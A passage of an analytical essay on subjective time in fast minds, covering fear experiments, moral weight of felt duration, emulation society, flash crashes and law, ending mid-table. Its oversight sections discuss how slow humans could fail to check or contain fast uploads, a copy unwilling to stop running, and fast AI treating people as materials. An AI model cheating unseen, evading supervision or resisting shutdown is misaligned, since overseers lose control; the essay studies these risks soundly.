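To test whether fear speeds up vision, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net, a fall of about 2.5 seconds (*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, 2007). Each volunteer carried a device that alternated between a number and its negative image, slightly too fast to read normally. If fear let people see more moments in each second, they should have been able to read the number as they fell.

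Afterwards, the volunteers judged that their own falls had lasted 36 per cent longer than other people's. Someone who correctly judged another person's fall at 2.5 seconds would have judged her own at 3.4. But the researchers found no sign that anyone's vision had become faster. They concluded that subjective time has separate components that can change independently.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that falling people see more frames, but it is less informative about whether they think faster. In *Slow time perception can be learned*, Buckley (2014) lists four explanations for why time seems slow in emergencies: the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes it faster, or memory stores it more densely. Buckley reports that Arstila and Phillips reject the first and last explanations, argue for faster processing and leave the second open.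 The flashing numbers tested the speed of vision, so a volunteer whose thoughts raced would still have failed to read them. The volunteers gave their estimates after landing, so the 36 per cent reflects how long they later judged the fall to be, which may differ from how long it felt while they were falling.

Animals provide another kind of evidence. A light that flashes fast enough looks steady, and the rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. In 2013 Kevin Healy and colleagues compared vertebrates and found that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to have higher thresholds. Mogensen gives these figures:

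| Animal | Flashes a second at which a light looks steady | One clock hour, if the threshold measured subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 15 minutes |
| Human | About 60 | 1 hour |
| Pied flycatcher (a small bird) | 146 | 2.4 hours |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 | 3.3 to 5.8 hours |

The last column assumes that the flicker-fusion threshold tracks subjective time, which may well be false. In Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, the philosopher Jason Schukraft put the chance that it roughly does so at about 40 per cent, even under ideal conditions. Rethink Priorities also reports that the few relevant experiments suggest the threshold does not track people's estimates of duration. Differences between species could have evolved for other reasons. Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues, in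 *The speed of sight*, link them to the demands of each animal's way of life, and a bird that catches flies needs to see fast movement regardless of how it experiences time. When Schukraft reviewed the field, he found only a handful of studies that tried to measure differences in people's subjective experience of time, and none in other animals.

The falling volunteers gave longer estimates of duration, but their vision did not speed up, so even in humans the speed of vision is a poor guide to how long an event seems.

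Neither kind of evidence settles what would happen in a brain that sped up uniformly. In the fall, some mental processes may have changed while vision did not, and a flycatcher differs from a person in its eyes, its brain and much else. An upload at s = 1,000 with a fast enough camera could see a light flicker at up to 60,000 flashes a second and would easily read Stetson's numbers. Its makers could have predicted both results from the value of s. If they tested it with a simulated light in simulated surroundings, the threshold would be 60 flashes per subjective second, as before. These tests could show how fast the upload processed what it saw, but not how much it experienced.

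### Whether a longer-feeling hour counts for more

Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", under which, where the duration of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". If so, an hour-long headache in a mind running at 1,000 times normal speed is about as bad as an ordinary headache that lasts six weeks. The principle would also affect how society should divide resources or set prison sentences. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say explicitly that they are not arguing for the principle, so its defence comes from others.

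The simplest argument is that a person's life goes well or badly from her own point of view, so its length should be measured from there too. *The Subject in Subjective Time* strengthens this argument with a game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. A player puts on a headset, lives an entire human life and takes the headset off a few minutes later. Few people would agree that those decades of love and grief counted for only a few minutes. The player's memories don't explain the value of those decades either. If the game had only given him false memories of a long life, he would feel the same when he took off the headset, but far less would have happened to him.

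Schukraft compares duration with intensity. If two people receive the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, the pain matters, not the voltage. He sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen replies in a forum post, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, with the example of a hand on a hot stove. How long the burning sensation lasts matters in itself, unlike how long the hand touches the stove. But a clock can time the sensation as well as the contact. The comparison with intensity therefore shows that we should measure the experience instead of its cause, but not whether we should measure it in clock time or subjective time.

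Mogensen's main objection is that felt duration seems unimportant once someone explains what it is. If it is the speed of thought, a pain feels longer because other thoughts move faster alongside it. He sees no reason why that alone should make the pain worse. Faster thoughts might make someone focus more on her pain, but then the pain would be more intense, not longer. He also doubts that amounts of thought have a common unit. Comparing how much a person and a very different animal have thought could be like asking whether more electric charge has passed through a wire than water through a pipe.

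*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that people who consider Mogensen's question picture a worrier whose thoughts race while the part of her that feels pain runs at its usual speed. If that part sped up too, she would see the world in slow motion, and it would be much less obvious that the extra speed was irrelevant to her pain.

This reply is convincing for uploads. Arstila and Phillips's account is about thoughts that accompany perception, but a uniform speed-up also accelerates the processing of the pain itself, so the upload's headache goes through a thousand times as many changes in a clock hour as a person's would. The problem of units also disappears when we compare one person's emulation at two speeds, since both runs go through the same kinds of thought, but it remains when we compare people with turtles.

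Mogensen asks why, if felt duration is the number of frames, dividing a pain into more frames should make it worse. Minds without frames also seem possible, and it's unclear how to count their experiences. If an unbroken stretch of consciousness counted as one experience, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second. Counting a computer's steps would be no better, because halving an emulation's time step from 0.1 to 0.05 milliseconds would double the count but hardly change the mind.

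He considers two ways in which more frames could make pain worse. One is that finer frames would capture peaks of pain that coarser ones average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and the intensity alternates between 2 and 6. Someone who feels each level suffers an average badness of 20, while someone who feels only the average intensity, 4, suffers 16. This would not apply to a steady pain, which has no peaks.

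The other is that pain might come in short bursts, with unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness between them. More frequent bursts would then fill more of each hour. This could only help so much, because the gaps eventually run out. The greatest possible increase is:

maximum increase = 1 + (length of gap ÷ length of burst)

If bursts of experience last 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 10, filling the gaps with extra bursts can make an hour of pain at most 1.25 times worse. A thousandfold increase would be possible only if people were normally unconscious for 99.9 per cent of their waking lives. As Mogensen points out, pain is still measured by clock time on this explanation. The only change is that the pain is no longer assumed to have filled the whole hour.

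The limit would not apply if each frame took no time at all. We would then have to count frames instead of adding up their lengths, and an hour could hold any number of them. *The Subject in Subjective Time* credits this idea to Michael St. Jules but considers it unlikely. Neurons have no obvious instants to count, since even a single spike takes about a millisecond.

Schukraft gave a 70 per cent chance that animals differ in their rate of subjective experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen prefers 10 to 30 per cent, mainly because he doubts that these differences matter morally, and he stresses that his figure is unstable. In his 2023 version he takes seriously the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself, and that something else explains why longer pains are worse.

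### Replays, pauses and copies

Much of the support for subjective time comes from imagining the same experience at different speeds. Mogensen describes a woman called Simone, with tiny probes that record her neural activity from birth to death. After she dies, a computer reruns her recorded life, perhaps over decades or in under an hour. If Simone lived to 80, fitting her life into an hour would require running it about 700,000 times faster. Every run contains the same joys and pains in the same order, and she could not tell from her experience which run she was in. Many people conclude that all the runs are equally good for her.

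The table applies this to a single recorded hour in which Simone has a headache. It shows how much headache there is under three ways of counting, if every run is conscious.

| Run | Clock time | Clock time without pauses | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| s = 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |
| s = 0.001, with every process slowed evenly | 41.7 days | 41.7 days | 1 hour |
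| Normal speed, with a year's pause halfway | 1 year and 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Two identical runs at s = 1,000 | 7.2 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 2 hours |

If clock time determines how much an experience matters, the slow run is a million times worse than the fast one. Simone's carers could then improve her life by running its painful hours quickly and its happy hours slowly, even though she would never notice a difference.

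Mogensen accepts that fast and slow runs may differ in value. He argues that two experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels the same pain for two. Each instant t of the shorter pain can be paired with instant 2t of the longer one. Neither mind could tell the paired instants apart, yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

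The example works against anyone who relies only on whether a mind can tell its experiences apart. But it leaves out how much processing each mind does. If the second mind does twice as much as the first, its pain also lasts twice as long in subjective time, and everyone agrees that it is worse. In the case that matters for Simone, the second mind does the same processing at half the speed, and its pain is not obviously worse.

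Another argument for treating the runs as equal is that they all carry out the same computation, and the standard mathematical model of a computer does not specify how long a step takes. Mogensen replies that this is a well-known gap in the model, not a discovery about minds. Real thinking takes time, so a full account of consciousness has to include its timing. This reply is fair, but it shows only that timing could matter and gives no reason to think that a slower run contains more pain.

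Pauses make clock time harder to defend. If a computer stops for a year between two steps of Simone's headache, it is hard to believe that she suffers for a year. Mogensen can agree, because he counts only the time that pain fills, and a paused mind may feel nothing. But pauses can account for all of the slowdown in a slow run. A computer could run Simone at normal speed for a microsecond, stop for 999 microseconds and repeat. Her hour would take 41.7 days, as in an evenly slowed run, but she would be active for only one hour of that time.

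A commenter on Mogensen's post notes that ordinary processors work somewhat like this. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the delay between steps but barely changes how fast signals move within each one. Suppose signals take 0.2 nanoseconds to cross a chip that starts a new step every 0.25 nanoseconds. If an engineer halves the clock speed, a new step starts every 0.5 nanoseconds, but the signals still take 0.2 nanoseconds to cross. The program takes twice as long, and all the extra time is spent waiting. If waiting contains no experience, the slower run is no worse by Mogensen's measure.

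That would not make every run equal, because a faster chip might also move signals more quickly, and slowing an analogue chip could stretch every event in it. Someone who counts active clock time would have to check the hardware before saying how bad Simone's headache was, even if she behaved the same way on every machine.

Copies raise a similar problem, which is whether two brains in exactly the same state share one experience or have one each. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that they have one each. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, so there would be no moral objection to it. If he is right, playing Simone's hour twice produces two separate experiences of her headache.

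Suppose an engineer has a headache, and a computer can run her at s = 1,000 for one clock hour. The computer could instead run a thousand copies of her that take turns, each paused while the others run, so that each copy's average speed is normal. Or the thousand copies could run without pauses on a thousand slower computers. Each arrangement contains a thousand hours of headache in subjective time. Measured in clock time, excluding pauses, the first two contain one hour and the third contains a thousand. Yet no copy could tell whether she was taking turns or had a computer to herself.

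For a functionalist, this is a strong reason to count subjective time, because the copies' states work together in the same way in both arrangements. Someone who agrees with Tononi or Seth that consciousness depends on the physical system can accept that hardware changes how much pain there is. The choice between clock time and subjective time therefore depends partly on what makes a mind conscious.

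Even a functionalist may sometimes find it hard to count runs. Bostrom considers computers with unreliable parts, or with varying degrees of parallel processing, and argues that some of them would produce a fractional number of identical experiences. If so, an engineer who added backup processors to protect an upload from faults might also partly duplicate its experiences, such as a headache.

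## How minds of different speeds could deal with one another

A fast upload and a person with a living brain would struggle to hold an ordinary conversation. If the person spoke for five seconds, an upload at s = 1,000 would wait 83 subjective minutes for the sentence to end, and one at s = 1,000,000 would wait about 58 subjective days. If the upload at s = 1,000 spoke a five-second sentence at its own pace, the sentence would last five thousandths of a second to the person, at a pitch far above human hearing.

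### Distance

Uploads of equal speed could talk easily, but only if they were close together. At the speed of light, a question sent 10,000 km and its reply take at least 0.067 seconds. That is 67 subjective seconds at s = 1,000 and about 18.5 subjective hours at s = 1,000,000. Financial firms already pay to shorten such delays. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) describes a planned $300 million transatlantic cable that would cut the round trip by 5 milliseconds, to under 60. Over that cable, an upload at s = 1,000 would still wait about a subjective minute for each reply.

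Suppose two uploads can put up with a gap of a quarter of a subjective second before each answer. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest distance = speed of light × 0.25 seconds ÷ (2 × s)

| Speed-up factor s | Greatest distance for easy conversation | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,500 km | Anywhere on Earth |
| 100 | 375 km | A small country |
| 1,000 | 37.5 km | A large city |
| 1,000,000 | 37.5 m | One building |

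Heat would make the last arrangement difficult. Even by the lowest estimate of the computing a brain needs, each upload at s = 1,000,000 would use 17 gigawatts, so two in one building would give off as much heat as a country's power stations.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most emulations to live in dense cities and to run within a factor of four of s = 1,000. The formula above gives them a range of about 9 to 150 km. He also expects typical speeds to fall slowly as the cities spread, because signals would take longer to cross them.

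### Ways to bridge a speed gap

A fast upload could slow to s = 1 whenever it met a person. If it normally ran at s = 1,000, it would experience only half an hour during a half-hour meeting, while colleagues who stayed at that speed would experience about three weeks.

If the slower party is also an upload, it makes more sense for that party to speed up. At s = 1,000 the meeting would be over in 1.8 seconds, and the computing would cost about the same as at normal speed. But the slower upload would have to move to a faster machine, and if copying it across took 13 minutes, the fast upload would wait nine subjective days. Firms that held many such meetings would probably want computers that could run at several speeds. This approach would not help someone with a living brain.

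An upload could also pause while the person was speaking and then take in the whole sentence at once. It could think for ten subjective minutes and reply after 0.6 seconds. Pausing would spare it the boredom and save computing, but it would fall as far behind its colleagues as if it had slowed down. The person might also object to negotiating with someone who had ten minutes to prepare every remark.

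Or the upload could use the gaps to talk to other people. A commenter on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggests that a very fast mind could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. If listening and answering took the upload as much subjective time as they take people, the limit at s = 1,000 would be nearer one thousand. If each exchange lasted ten seconds, the upload would return to any one conversation after almost three subjective hours, and the 999 others in between could confuse it.

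Letters avoid the problem of slow speech because they arrive whole. But an average typist needs about four minutes to write 200 words, which the upload would experience as a 65-hour wait. In one clock hour, an upload typing at the same subjective pace would produce about three million words, which would take a person over 200 hours to read. It would have to send a summary, and the person would have to trust its choice of what to leave out.

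An assistant acting as a go-between could write that summary. At s = 32, it would be about equally far in speed from the person and the upload. A person's five-second sentence would last a little under three minutes for the assistant, and the upload would wait about as long for a sentence that took the assistant five seconds of its own time to say. For every thousand hours the upload worked, the assistant would have 32 hours to study the results and prepare a briefing. The assistant would need paying, and it might misunderstand or slant what it passed on. It also couldn't shorten the upload's wait for a decision that only the person could make.

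A slow upload facing a long negotiation might send a fast copy of itself. At s = 1,000, the copy could bargain for a subjective week and report back ten minutes later. Because it would start with the original's knowledge and aims, it would be easier to trust than a hired agent. But nobody knows how to merge two sets of memories, so the original would learn only what the copy reported. After living a week of its own, the copy might also not want to stop running.

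### Hanson's society of emulations

Hanson thinks these difficulties would lead emulations to cluster around a few standard speeds, because those that often talked to one another would benefit from running at the same speed. Emulations that dealt with people would stay near s = 1. His prediction assumes that changing speed is inconvenient. If it were easy, an emulation could work as fast as it liked and slow down for the occasional distant call. Hanson expects hardware to be specialised for particular speeds, so a change of speed would usually mean a change of computer. That is a guess about engineering, and his prediction would be weaker if hardware ran well at many speeds.

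He expects managers to be the fastest group. One very fast emulation might fill the top thousand management posts in a large organisation, or write an entire complicated program, and so avoid explaining its decisions to a thousand colleagues. This assumes better coordination is worth more than the specialist skills a single mind would lack. That is quite plausible for a large program whose parts must fit together exactly, but less so for a company that makes both medicines and aircraft, where one manager's blind spot would affect every department.

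Among emulations with physical bodies, faster ones would have smaller bodies, because short limbs swing more quickly. A commenter on Critch's post points out that making the same drone move 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times as much energy, since energy rises with the square of speed. A smaller body would avoid this but be little use for lifting goods made for people. Hanson expects most emulations to live and work in virtual reality anyway, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*.

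In his account, faster emulations would also have higher status. They would tend to be bosses, own more and hear news first, while the slow would include retired emulations and ordinary humans. Because speeds cluster, distinct classes would form. Slow emulations might still earn some respect for taking a long view. This assumes that emulations would admire much the same things as people do now, yet according to the book's website, they "reject many of the values we hold dear".

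Emulations would retire to slower speeds because running slowly costs less. Reason explains that a fast emulation would age sooner in clock time but might earn enough to live on its investments at a very low speed. It could also store itself and wake now and then to see what had changed. Both options assume that its savings, and the society that honours them, would last. Grace remarks that at the slowest speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying". At a ten-billionth of human speed, a thousand years would pass in about three subjective seconds, so the retired emulation would have no chance to object if somebody decided to switch it off.

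The economist Bryan Caplan made broader criticisms in several posts for Econlib (2016), including that Hanson barely discusses biological humans, who in this scenario become rich and idle almost immediately. Hanson had replied that very little happens to them during the era he describes. His reply makes more sense given the difference in speed. If the era lasted two clock years, an emulation at s = 1,000 would experience two thousand years, while biological humans would experience only two. Caplan called the explanation "bizarre", and he has a point, because sudden wealth could alter politics and family life well within two years.

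In another Econlib post, Caplan argued that the book tacitly treats emulations as fully human. He estimated that about 2 per cent of it is devoted to biological humans, and said an author undecided on the question would have given them about half. He also thought Hanson greatly overstated how good the emulations' lives would be. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson concedes that most would be poor and spend much of their time working, but says they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain and could look forward to a comfortable retirement of indefinite length. The comfort of such a retirement must depend partly on how much of it an emulation experiences.

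### Checking the work of a faster mind

Whoever employed a fast upload would soon have more of its work than they could check. The number of people needed is:

checkers per upload = s × (time to check a piece of work ÷ time to do it)

If checking takes a tenth as long as the work, checking the output of one upload at s = 1,000 would keep a hundred people busy. Checking a random 1 per cent of it would need only one person. That would catch an upload that was often careless, but probably not one that cheated once, on something important. Computers can check some work automatically, such as a mathematical proof written in a formal language. For the rest, the employer could hire other fast uploads to check. Copies of the original worker would be the cheapest choice, but they would tend to miss the same errors it did.

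An employer who controlled the computer could also make the upload stop and wait for approval. Suppose it worked for one subjective day, or 86 seconds, and then paused for half an hour while a person reviewed the results. Its average speed would fall from s = 1,000 to about 46. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the time spent on human review limits the overall speed, so a firm would be under pressure to check less if its rivals did. If the upload kept running while its supervisor slept for eight hours, it would work for 333 subjective days unsupervised.

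Vinge doubted that keepers who thought much more slowly than their captive could hold it for long.

A slow mind might make up for some of the difference in speed if it could inspect the fast one. Hanson expects the fast mind to do the inspecting instead. A faster mind has more time to compose its expression, and he imagines fast bosses reading their subordinates' emotions directly from the hardware while concealing their own. Before depending on the work of fast uploads, people who wanted to supervise them would have to insist on a right to inspect them.

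### Who acts first, and whether the slow could bargain

If a person and an upload at s = 1,000 receive the same news and the person takes a minute to respond, the upload will have had more than 16 subjective hours to consider it. The upload would win almost any contest decided by who acts first.

Critch's post describes how he tries to convey such an advantage by showing people a slow-motion film from a railway station, in which hardly anyone seems to move, and asking them to imagine AI systems that think and act ten million times faster than we do. To such systems, he says, people would be "nearly-stationary plant-like or rock-like" objects that could easily be taken apart for their materials. He tried the comparison on about 30 people, showing the film to roughly half of them, and reports that those who saw it spent more time working out for themselves how things could go wrong. This is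 evidence that the comparison holds people's attention, but not that it is accurate.

Some of Critch's readers objected that a whole mind was very unlikely to run ten million times faster, and that actions would not speed up as much as thoughts. Others thought the argument worked with a much smaller speedup. One compared a hundredfold advantage to a war in which one side has only four days in each year. Another reader calculated from the film's frame rates that it was slowed only about 26 times, so even the film shows a difference far below ten million.

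But people, unlike plants, can bargain. They can make threats and promises, and at first they would own the power stations and chip factories that fast minds depended on. Suppose workers at a power station went on strike for a day, keeping existing uploads running but refusing to supply power to new machines. People would lose a day, while an upload at s = 1,000 that needed one of those machines would wait 2.7 subjective years.

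Economic theory suggests that this could favour the slow. In a standard model of bargaining, two parties take turns to make offers, and each one's share depends on how impatient the other is. If a person and an upload at s = 1,000 equally disliked waiting a subjective year, the person would get over 99.9 per cent of whatever they were dividing. The upload could escape this by pausing between offers or doing other work. It could also spend the delay looking for ways to do without the person. A commenter on Critch's post observed that AI systems that bypass people would have an advantage over those that wait for them, and the same applies to uploads. The slow could therefore bargain only as long as they controlled something the fast needed, so they would do better to settle the terms early.

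### Automated trading

Stock markets already bring together participants of very different speeds. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a chip designed to prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a second, while a person usually needs about a second to notice something and react. The chip is more than a million times faster at this one small task.

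On 6 May 2010, during the flash crash, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 900 points in less than five minutes and recovered most of its losses in the next fifteen. Staff of two regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to a fund's automated sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 share index and were worth $4.1 billion. As J. R. Varma explains in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, the program was set to make up 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.

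Most participants' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, but some high-frequency firms kept trading because their programs still calculated that they would profit, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). A five-second pause finally stopped the fall in prices. The Chicago exchange's computers halted E-Mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m., according to an extract from the regulators' report in Mother Jones (2010). Buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed.

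Not everyone accepts the regulators' account. The data company Nanex blamed delayed and overloaded price feeds, and found that the fund's program did most of its selling after prices reached their lowest point. Varma thought the report offered few convincing explanations. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe. Both the regulators and a later study concluded that high-frequency traders worsened the fall but did not start it.

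Johnson and colleagues looked for price jumps too quick for anyone to react to. They counted a jump if a share's price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within a second and a half. Between 2006 and 2011 they found 18,520, about a dozen per trading day. Jumps lasting more than a second followed the usual statistical pattern of price movements, but shorter ones did not. For falls, the pattern changed at about 650 milliseconds, roughly the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that she is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that machines trade only with other machines on timescales shorter than that.

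Their model offers a reason for the jumps. Each trader picks from a limited set of strategies based on recent price movements:

number of strategies = 2^(m + 1)

Here m is the number of past price movements that a strategy takes into account. Very fast programs have to be simple, so their m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and a hundred traders average about six to each. Many then buy or sell at the same moment, and the price moves sharply. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price swings four times as large in the crowded market, but only twice as large in the uncrowded one.

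The model fits the data, but other researchers have found simpler explanations. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 such jumps and attributed 68 per cent to a type of order that takes all the offers on one exchange even when other exchanges have better prices. In 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent over 58 trades in under 400 milliseconds, then recovered at once. All but one of those trades were marked as this type of order.

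Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 price jumps among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar group in 2021. A third of the 2021 jumps came on one day in January, during a rush to buy shares that other investors had bet against. The largest jumps tended to involve little trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand. They concluded that the main cause was a brief shortage of offers, which a person could create as easily as a machine by cancelling some orders or placing a large one. So even when an event is too fast for people to stop, speed may not have caused it.

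Regulators responded to the flash crash with more pauses. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that from June 2010, exchanges had to stop trading for five minutes in a share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 regulators began to replace this rule with limits on how far a share's price can move before trading pauses. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limits permanent. It cites an analysis by SEC economists, who found some evidence, depending on the method, that the limits reduced extreme short-lived swings more than the earlier rule had.

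Pauses have drawbacks too. Critics warned in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* that traders might rush to sell as soon as a halt ended. On 24 August 2015, nearly half the shares held by certain funds did not start trading on time, partly because of safeguards. The funds' own prices plunged, which set off 1,278 further halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Regulators later required a share's main exchange to hold an auction before trading could restart.

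Automated trading is some evidence that slow people can limit what fast systems do. People have to write the rules beforehand and let machines apply them, because nobody could decide to halt trading in the time available. They also need a point of control, such as an exchange that every trade passes through. Uploads that dealt with one another privately would have no such point unless somebody controlled their computers.

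A halt would also affect uploads differently, because they could keep thinking while trading was stopped. The table shows how long an upload at s = 1,000 would have to plan its next move during each halt. The market-wide halts come from the rules described by the SEC.

| Halt | Clock time | Subjective time at s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| E-Mini contracts, 6 May 2010 | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Single share, rule of June 2010 | 5 minutes | 3.5 days |
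| Whole market, smaller falls | 15 minutes | 10.4 days |
| Whole market, fall of 20 per cent | Up to 6.5 hours | Up to 9 months |

An advisory committee worried that a five-second trading halt might be too short for traders to absorb important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. If some traders were fast uploads, a longer halt would help the slower traders catch up with the news but would give the uploads more subjective time to prepare than anyone else. Regulators would have to pause the uploads as well as the trading to put both groups on equal terms.

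Trading programs cannot use a halt in this way, because they only follow the strategies people give them. Uploads could study the rules for gaps and negotiate with one another. They would also have time for more complicated strategies, which in Johnson's model would reduce crowding. But if a thousand traders were copies of one successful upload, they might all reach the same conclusion and try to sell at once.

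## Rights, votes and penalties when minds run at different speeds

Lawmakers set time limits for people who all live at about the same pace. Under those limits, an upload running at s = 1,000 would live through 4,000 subjective years during a four-year term of office, 20,000 during a 20-year patent, and nearly three during a day's wait for a court. If lawmakers measured every limit in the upload's subjective time instead, people with living brains would face a general election every day and a half.

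### Clock time or subjective time

The table shows what would happen to some common limits at s = 1,000.

| Limit | Subjective length if the law follows clock time | Clock length if the law follows the upload's subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| One-day wait for a hearing | 2.7 years | 86 seconds |
| 30 days to appeal | 82 years | 43 minutes |
| Four-year term of office | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
| Voting age of 18 | 18,000 years | 6.6 days |
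| 20-year patent | 20,000 years | 7.3 days |

A right to a prompt hearing protects whoever is waiting, so it makes most sense to measure the wait in subjective time. But no human judge could hear a case within 86 seconds. Courts would need judges who ran as fast as the upload, or would have to offer to pause the upload until the hearing.

Time to appeal is different, because the upload's opponent may be a person. Thirty clock days would give the person a fair chance, but would give the upload 82 subjective years to prepare its arguments. The court could limit the length of the documents, but not how much thinking the upload did to prepare them.

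Patents give inventors time to recover their costs before rivals copy them. How long that takes depends more on tests and customers than on how fast the inventor thinks. A week-long patent on a new drug would be worthless because the drug would still need years of trials. But if uploads running a thousand times faster than humans sold software only to one another, they might recover their costs within a week, and a 20-year patent would then hold back improvements for 20,000 subjective years.

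Terms of office are harder to settle, because one government may rule both groups. At s = 1,000, uploads could elect their own councils every 35 hours for matters that affected only them and share a slower national election with everyone else, but they would still spend 4,000 subjective years under each national government. Voting ages are meant to ensure maturity, which suggests counting them in subjective time. A child raised in a simulation at the same speed would then reach voting age within a week of clock time, and anyone who controlled the computer could raise new voters every week.

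Giving different minds different deadlines isn't necessarily discriminatory. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, because the beings' interests may differ.

Bostrom and Shulman's propositions, which a Cambridge law and politics journal listed for publication in 2025, also raise the worry that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might keep happening as often as they do now, but in digital minds' subjective time. If a country of uploads at s = 1,000 had one revolution per subjective century, its human residents would live through one about every five weeks, or 800 in an 80-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely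 stable peace. That would be hard to achieve, because institutions would have to survive 80,000 subjective years to protect one person for life.

### Claims on resources

A person who already has a good home and good doctors gets little extra life from another million dollars. An upload could spend the money on running faster and fit more subjective years into the same clock time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, and list speed as one of nine ways to create one.

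The philosopher Robert Nozick had already imagined such beings, which he called utility monsters, as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. If a monster gains more from every resource than anyone else loses, utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom agree that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarian reasoning implies that we should give them all our resources and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They do not recommend this, and look for a way to avoid it.

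Uploads running on present hardware would not be super-beneficiaries. Even on the lowest estimate of the computing a brain needs, a subjective year would use about 150,000 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $15,000, which many people could live on for a year. A hundredfold improvement in efficiency would reduce the cost to $150, and a million dollars would then buy over 6,600 subjective years. A subjective year costs about the same at any moderate speed, so running faster would not make well-being cheaper, but it would let a single mind buy more of it in each calendar year.

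*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom mix up two cases: a single digital mind that outweighs a human, and many digital minds that together do so. Speed falls under the first case and copying under the second, and the two cases call for different remedies.

Equal shares per person would solve the problem of different speeds. Suppose a government divides a basic income of $20 billion among a million residents, giving each $20,000. An upload could spend its share on 133 subjective years, at the lower price, without taking anything from its neighbours. But if uploads made a billion copies of themselves, each share would fall to about $20, enough to run an upload for seven subjective weeks or support a human for less than half a day. Sharing the money according to benefit would be worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom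 point out that officials would then choose a year of life for a digital mind over a day for a human.

Limits on creating minds would deal with copying. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably ration permits, or make parents put up enough money to support each child. If we would accept such limits on ourselves, we could fairly apply them to uploads. The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further and argues that we have reason not to create any beings with stronger claims than ours. Anyone who thinks we have duties only to people who already exist could agree with him.

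Neither kind of limit would stop an existing upload from speeding up, because speeding up creates no new mind. Shulman and Bostrom note that the gains from speed therefore count even for people who give no weight to possible future minds. Those people would need some other reason to resist the fast upload's claim, such as doubt about adding up well-being in this way. Someone can accept that subjective years matter and still think a mind that has lived 5,000 of them has a weaker claim to the next one than a child has. If Vinge was right that a mind of fixed capacity eventually repeats itself, its later centuries may be worth less anyway.

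Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it over 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. But the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it equalled all of today's. At Hanson's rate of one doubling a month, that would take a little over 13 months, if energy supplies allowed it. People who accepted the bargain early would be poor until then, and they would have to trust a vastly larger and faster population to honour it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to honour it, though they acknowledge that designing minds to consent may itself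 be wrong.

### Counting votes

*Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, asked readers what should happen to "one person, one vote" if people could copy themselves repeatedly. Speed raises a similar question. Suppose ten residents vote on a new power station. The six with living brains vote no, and the four uploads vote yes. The table shows the result under three voting rules in each of three cases: the uploads do nothing, each upload made one copy a year ago, or one upload spent the past year at s = 1,000. Everyone else runs at s = 1.

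| | One vote per mind | One vote per subjective year lived in the past clock year | One vote per original person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No, 6–4 | No, 6–4 | No, 6–4 |
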